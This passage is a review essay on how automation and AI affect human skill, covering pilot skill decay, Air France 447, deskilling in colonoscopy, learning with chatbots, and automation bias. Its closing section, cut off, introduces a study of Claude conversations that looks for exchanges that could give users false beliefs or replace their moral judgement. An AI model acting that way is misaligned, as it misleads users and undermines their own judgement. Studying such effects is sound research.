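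An automatic controller usually fails because something unusual has happened, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less. The controller may also have hidden the start of the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Strauch's 2017 article, also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people were better at noticing failures when they controlled a system by hand than when they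 monitored an automatic one.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on their experience of running them by hand, which later operators would not have. She did not measure how much skill operators lose, or how fast.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Each flew beside a copilot who carried out orders but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

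To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots fly first with the autopilot following a programmed route, then by hand with a display that showed which way to steer, and finally by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this last kind of flying at work, yet most did it reasonably well. While approaching the airport area on basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 assignments, compared with none on autopilot, and missed their altitude by more than 300 feet on five, compared with one on autopilot. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on seven, compared with four on autopilot and 11 when they hand-flew with the steering display. None of these differences was statistically significant. Speed errors were most frequent when the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away. During this busy phase, they made 12 speed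 errors in 32 assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route. All 16 had learned this in training, and none still practised it. Fifteen could tune to the beacon, and 15 reached it. But the pilots missed an assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet, whereas altitude errors in the hand-flying test averaged less than 1,000 feet. The researchers also made instruments fail without telling the pilots and disabled the system that warns of such failures. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems recognising these failures and navigating than controlling the aircraft.

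This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine control movements to suffer, but it fits a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

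About every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted away from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. The frequency of a pilot's mind wandering with the automation on was associated with performance on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The association could also arise because some pilots are more attentive than others, with or without automation.

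The researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. They inferred that skills had decayed from the pilots' poor performance on tasks they had previously learned.

### Air France 447

One of the hidden failures in Casner's simulator was a blockage in the system that measures airspeed. A similar blockage set off the crash of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report on the crash in 2012.

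The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls, the captain having left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes. One of the displayed speeds fell from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot who was flying took manual control, moved the stick rapidly from side to side, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose for a while.

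The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But from 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot raised it instead. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. By then all the speed readings had become invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings and the warning came back, which made the right action seem wrong. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

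Much of this follows Bainbridge's sequence. The crew had spent hours supervising, the automation stopped when its information became unreliable, and the copilots had to act before they understood the situation. Flight hours are also a poor measure of practice on long routes. The captain had flown 346 hours in the previous six months but made only 15 take-offs and 18 landings.

The Air France 447 accident is weaker evidence that the pilots had lost a skill. The BEA lists the copilot's inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes, but not skill decay. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they had no such skill to forget. The BEA, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot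 disconnection", which the lack of training made worse. More frequent practice of ordinary hand-flying might therefore have helped these pilots less than one realistic exercise at cruising altitude.

### Accountants without their software

People can also forget ordinary work they once did every day. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues, who followed a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

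This is closer to skill decay in the strict sense than the Air France case, because the accountants had once known how to do the work. It was also less dangerous, because an accountant who has forgotten a procedure can usually look it up or ask a colleague, and late accounts are easier to recover from than an aircraft stall. The employer may still have a problem if nobody in the office can tell whether the system's figures are correct.

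### Colonoscopy in Poland

Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy have provided some of the most detailed evidence so far. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers among her patients.

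Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

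*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
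|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% (226/795) | 25.3% (186/734) | 22.4% (145/648) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) |

The middle column is a reason for caution about the Polish result. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had before it was introduced. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas to find. Or the doctors' own searching may have become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline in skill during the trials may have lowered the detection rate in the comparison group, making AI look more useful than it is.

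There is some reason to suspect this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, more than a third of the records lacked a reason for the examination, so the researchers could not fully check whether the two groups were alike.

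The detection rate also fell much more among the women than the men. Among the 14 men, it fell by 2.9 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among the five women, it fell by 15.1 points, from 37.5% to 22.4%, the same as the men's final rate. Those five doctors account for roughly two-thirds of the total fall. An unusually high rate tends to move back towards the average when measured again, so part of their decline may have had nothing to do with AI.

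Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did almost half of the later examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which Troya and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less carefully when no marks appear. This habit could form within weeks and might fade as quickly.

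### Does the Norwegian trial rule out a loss that large?

An odds ratio makes the studies easier to compare. The odds are the number of examinations that found something divided by the number that did not. In Poland they fell from 226/569, or 0.40, to 145/503, or 0.29, a ratio of 0.73. After allowing for age, sex and differences between doctors, Budzyń and colleagues put the ratio at 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors it was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

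The Norwegian interval only narrowly excludes a loss as large as the main Polish estimate. A ratio of 0.76 would still mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The simple difference between the Norwegian rates leads to a similar conclusion. It is a fall of 1.1 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of about 4.9 points to a rise of about 2.7.

That second interval is too narrow because it treats the examinations as independent, when only six doctors did all of them. Three of the six got worse and three got better, with changes ranging from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 13.4. Another six doctors might have produced quite a different average, so the trial does not firmly rule out a six-point loss among experienced doctors in general.

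The two studies also don't clearly contradict each other. A true ratio of 0.8 would fit both intervals. Dividing 0.69 by 0.93 gives 0.74, with an interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.03, which includes 1, so chance alone could account for the difference between the countries.

If the difference is real, the outcome measures may explain part of it. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian doctors judged by eye whether a polyp measured at least 5 mm. A doctor who began to miss only very small growths would do worse only on the Polish measure. This fits the Polish finding that the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per examination before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards.

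Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A bad habit might disappear once the AI is gone. But a Japanese study casts some doubt on this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre where half of the rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, even though AI remained in use in the others. However, the doctors also had three years to improve, which may have hidden a loss.

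The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the AI less. It did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked and made little use of it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with its help, and afterwards they were no worse than at the start. But they were still learning, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

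The mix of patients changed in Norway as well. The experienced doctors saw fewer people having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, a group in which about half the examinations found a polyp. That change would lower the detection rate slightly even if the doctors' skill stayed the same. Neither study followed a group of similar doctors who never used AI, which would have helped separate the effect of AI from such changes.

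### Does practice help?

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if managers rejected that idea. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also wanted operators to practise general strategies for solving problems. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice with failures.

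She proposed these remedies without testing them, and there is still little direct evidence about how much practice is enough. American rules require more recent practice for flying on instruments, which takes more mental work, than for flying in clear conditions. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear conditions, but loses the right to fly on instruments after only six months.

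The results also suggest that pilots may be practising the wrong skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but left on the display that showed them where to steer. That exercises hand-eye skills, which last fairly well anyway. A pilot who wants to keep the skills that fade faster would do better to work out the aircraft's position and next step before looking at the computer's answer.

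In a letter on colonoscopy, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors regularly work or train in simulation with the AI off, and that hospitals measure their performance with and without AI separately. Separate measurement would at least reveal a decline, but regular periods without AI may not be enough to prevent one. The doctors in the Polish study already had frequent AI-free days, so if AI did make them worse, those days did not prevent it.

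AI-free days may need to include feedback. Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a process works only by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on an AI-free day usually doesn't find out. If the hospital recorded the examination and ran the AI on the video afterwards, she could see what she had missed. This is reasonable to test, but nobody yet knows whether it would work. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

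### When losing a skill does not matter

Practice takes time, and some skills are not worth keeping. If a bottling machine can stop safely and cheaply whenever something goes wrong, nobody needs to be able to run it by hand in an emergency. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for such cases. She also thought human skill was useless against failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors. Those failures need a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Practice matters most between these extremes, when stopping is dangerous or expensive but a person has time to help, as in an aircraft in flight.

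Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish doctors may have been reallocating their skill. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They think this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The argument is sensible, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so there is little evidence that the doctors used their attention better elsewhere.

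A person may also need part of a skill to supervise the machine, even if she never does the whole task herself again. If aircraft no longer used radio beacons, a pilot could safely forget how to tune them, but she would still need to know roughly where the aircraft was to recognise a wrong position on the computer's map. Similarly, the accountants could more safely forget how to fill in a particular form than how to tell whether a total was plausible.

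A skill can matter to the person who has it even when the plant runs well without it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought an operator's status, at work and outside it, depended largely on his skill. She also thought that jobs with great responsibility and almost nothing to do were among the worst. The night-shift operators may have switched to manual to keep up their skills, but they may also have wanted to run the plant themselves.

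## How learners fail to acquire skills that a machine supplies

People who learn a job with a machine's help may never acquire the skills that experienced operators risk losing. This never-skilling is easy to miss because a learner's work can look good while the machine is helping.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task now, from learning, which is what she can still do later. This distinction, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls classical, explains how help can improve performance and harm learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe an exercise that asks pupils for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil who works it out has to know that parallel lines have the same slope, find that slope (2/3), and combine it with the point to get 2x − 3y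 + 13 = 0. If she gets stuck, she discovers which step she doesn't understand. If a chatbot gives her the equation, she gets the same mark as if she had solved it, but doesn't find out which steps she doesn't understand.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop abilities by attempting, failing and revising, so a tool that does these things for learners removes the part of the task that teaches them. But a chatbot can also explain why parallel lines have the same slope, perhaps better than their textbook does. Experiments are needed to show whether such explanations help learners more than the lost practice harms them.

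### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

Bastani and colleagues ran their experiment in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, with instructions to help with the problem and do what the pupil asked. The rest had a tutor based on the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and directions to ask for the pupil's own work, give hints and never reveal the full solution.

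The table gives the average scores out of 100, as estimated after allowing for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, the later version of the paper, reports the same figures. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores. Yet pupils with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

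The pupils' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they were copying. But the chatbot was also much less accurate than the tutor. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it may have taught some pupils the wrong method.

Bastani and colleagues think copying is the better explanation. The chatbot's reasoning errors on a practice problem lowered scores on that problem but had no clear further effect on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. This is reasonable evidence of copying, but it doesn't show what effect a more accurate chatbot would have had. For problems on which the chatbot made no errors, the same analysis estimates an exam loss of 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the true loss could be zero.

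### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Everyone could search the web, and half, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

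The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

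The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz tested. Effort alone doesn't seem to have been enough, because people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

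Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
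| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 programmers who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. We can't conclude from these scores that everyone can avoid the harm by asking better questions, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

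Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which may also have encouraged them to hand the work over to the AI. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. The result therefore applies to experienced people learning something new as well as to beginners.

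### Giving up sooner

Help might also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that would give them the answer to each problem on request. After 10 to 15 minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone, any of which they could skip. The table gives the results for those three problems.

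| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. That left 185 of the 191 people with AI and only 120 of the 163 without it. When the researchers improved the design by testing everyone before the assistant appeared, the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

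In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but here too, people had chosen how to use the assistant.

These experiments are weaker evidence about acquiring a skill than about motivation. Most participants already knew how to work with simple fractions, and the extra skipping could account for about half of the gap in solving in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, and a student preparing for an exam might not give up so easily.

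### Help that teaches

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI a week later.

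Part of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of the first test more often. Nobody appears to have cheated a week later. Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later.

Students in this experiment had little to gain by finishing early, but at home they can use the same chatbot to stop studying sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT, and reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The study is observational, so other changes could have contributed, but it covers a much longer period than the experiments.

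Workers can also learn from a machine that helps them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-service workers at a software company that introduced an assistant to suggest replies during online chats. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15%, and new workers gained the most. When it occasionally failed and the suggestions stopped, workers still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, a sign that they had learned from the suggestions rather than merely copied them. The improvement was small if the failure came after one month of use and clearer after three.

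These estimates are noisy, because failures were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. They also measure speed during the failures, not whether the customer's problem was solved. But ordinary experience probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since workers who had mostly ignored the suggestions did not improve when the assistant was down.

Tutoring systems have also done well in randomised trials, often against stronger competition than a textbook:

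- In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems themselves.
- Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested a model trained for teaching on 165 British pupils. After its help, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone.
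- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils revising science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils revising as usual. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them dropped out of the comparison group, which could have distorted the result.

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments on chatbots and tutors and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The typical result of giving students access to AI is therefore a modest benefit, rather than the harm found in Turkey.

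### Giving answers or making the learner work

The harm was greatest when people had the machine do the task for them, and small or absent when they asked it for explanations or had to produce the next step themselves. In a simple model by Contractor and Reyes, AI makes an hour of study more productive when a student uses it as a tutor. But she puts in less effort when it writes for her, because her own effort no longer improves the essay. The overall effect depends on how much she uses it in each way.

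The customer-service workers learned even though the assistant gave them finished replies, and those who followed it most closely learned the most. But they still had to decide which suggestions to use, and on average adopted only 38% of them. They then saw how the customer reacted, and met similar problems again. Finished solutions can also teach mathematics. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports learning gains of 17% with maths help written by ChatGPT, against 1.85% without help. An answer therefore seems to harm learning when it ends the learner's involvement, but it can be a useful example for her next attempt.

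The learner's existing knowledge may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by David Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. A senior lawyer can compare the machine's draft with the one she would have written, while a junior lawyer may not see why the draft is good.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Contractor and Reyes all let people choose how to use AI, so differences between the people may explain part of the results. The Turkish experiment assigned the kind of help at random, but its tutor had the correct solutions and its chatbot did not. A better test would give both systems the solutions and allow only one to reveal the answer.

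### An hour, a week or a career

Two of the studies, by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, tested people immediately after the help ended, and the Turkish pupils took each exam in the same session as their practice. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before testing. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies have not established a lasting decline after people stop using AI.

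A programmer who does badly on a quiz after an hour with Trio might catch up during a week of using it at work, or she might keep passing her errors to the assistant and never learn what they mean. Shen and Tamkin expect language-model agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less from the user, but they did not test agents. Their participants lost most in debugging, a skill that people also need to check an agent's code.

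*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that records of how people use AI at work can't establish whether it keeps learners from acquiring skills, because they capture the skills people already have much better than the formation of new ones. Researchers would have to follow trainees for years, regularly test them without AI, and compare them with similar trainees who had learned without it. That second group will become harder to find as AI spreads, and employers may stop offering the simple tasks beginners used to practise on.

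## How people come to defer to a machine's judgement

Even people who regularly practise a skill may accept a machine's wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. A pilot makes an error of commission if she acts on a false fire warning and shuts down a healthy engine. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a failing engine because no warning came on, although the gauges show the problem.

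Psychologists first studied these errors in flight simulators in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly a simulator in which a message reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Telling pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no clear difference, though those who already felt accountable checked more often.

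Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simplified flying task. Everyone had accurate gauges, and half the students also had a computer aid that usually announced important events correctly. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, 65% followed it. The students had no flying experience and nothing at stake, so professionals might have done better.

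### Doctors with wrong advice

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews experiments in which doctors made both kinds of error. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

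| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. Correct suggestions improved the radiologists' ratings, which explains part of the gap between the columns. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

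A smaller study tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through cases with a language model's suggestions. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. People also defer to human experts. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount.

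### Measuring the feeling of control

The sense of agency is a person's feeling that she controls her actions and, through them, events in the world. Researchers can ask people to rate this feeling, but people may answer according to what they think they ought to feel. Intentional binding provides a less direct measure. If you press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, you tend to judge the interval between the two as shorter than if something else had moved your finger. A shorter estimate suggests a stronger feeling of having caused the tone.

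Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this effect to study autopilots. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared in its path, the computer pointed out the conflict, and the aircraft had to change heading. The experiment had four levels of automation:

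- The participant chose the new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
- The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

Participants saw a message showing whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds after the command took effect. They estimated this delay after each trial. With each increase in automation, their estimates grew longer and their ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre fell. The two measures had a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.84, though each person's correlation was calculated from only four points. Automation had no clear effect on the estimates at the shortest delay.

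At the third level, participants pressed the same button as at the first level, but felt less control because the computer had already made the decision. Similarly, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes experiments in which people felt less agency when they acted under orders or had fewer options. Some researchers have proposed that a weak sense of agency is one reason operators fail to take over when automation breaks down, according to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. Berberian and colleagues measured how much control participants felt but not how well they flew, so they did not test this proposal.

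### Recruiters who felt in control

Participants in the autopilot experiment could see which steps the computer had taken, so their feeling of control roughly matched the control they had. When a machine influences a decision at an earlier stage, people may not notice. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions and that AI only did minor tasks. But many used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. One recruiter passed AI summaries to the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

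Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen applications and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was "still the responsible one" and the bot did only what she told it. She was partly right, since a manager who delegates work to an assistant also keeps some control by giving instructions. But interviews could reveal only the unsuitable candidates the agent approved. If it wrongly rejected a good candidate, she would probably never find out.

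The interviews are good evidence of how these recruiters understood their work. They don't show whether the AI changed who got the jobs, and recruiters who agreed to be interviewed may differ from the rest. Several also had little say in whether to use AI, because their employers had told them to.

### When workers check the answer

A larger survey suggests that people think less critically about a machine's work when they are confident in the machine. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples from 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers reported thinking critically in 555 (59%) of them. The odds of critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability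 to do the task.

The survey relies on workers' own reports and doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Someone who asks a program to correct the grammar of a routine email can reasonably trust it without thinking hard. Microsoft Research, where several of the survey's authors work, says people may check less when they consider a task unimportant but check more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

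However, some people failed to check the AI's answers because they lacked the time or knowledge, not by choice. A sales representative in Lee and colleagues' study reported having to meet a daily quota to keep the job and having little time to consider the AI's answers. Of the 319 workers, 44 mentioned lack of time, and 58 described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difficulty in a small study at a German university campus. In the last round, the 23 participants used AI most often for difficult problems, where they were less confident that they could prove the answer correct.

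### Handing over personal decisions

In private life, people sometimes ask a machine what they should value or how they should treat someone. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations. They looked for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the machine's, or lead them to act against their own values.

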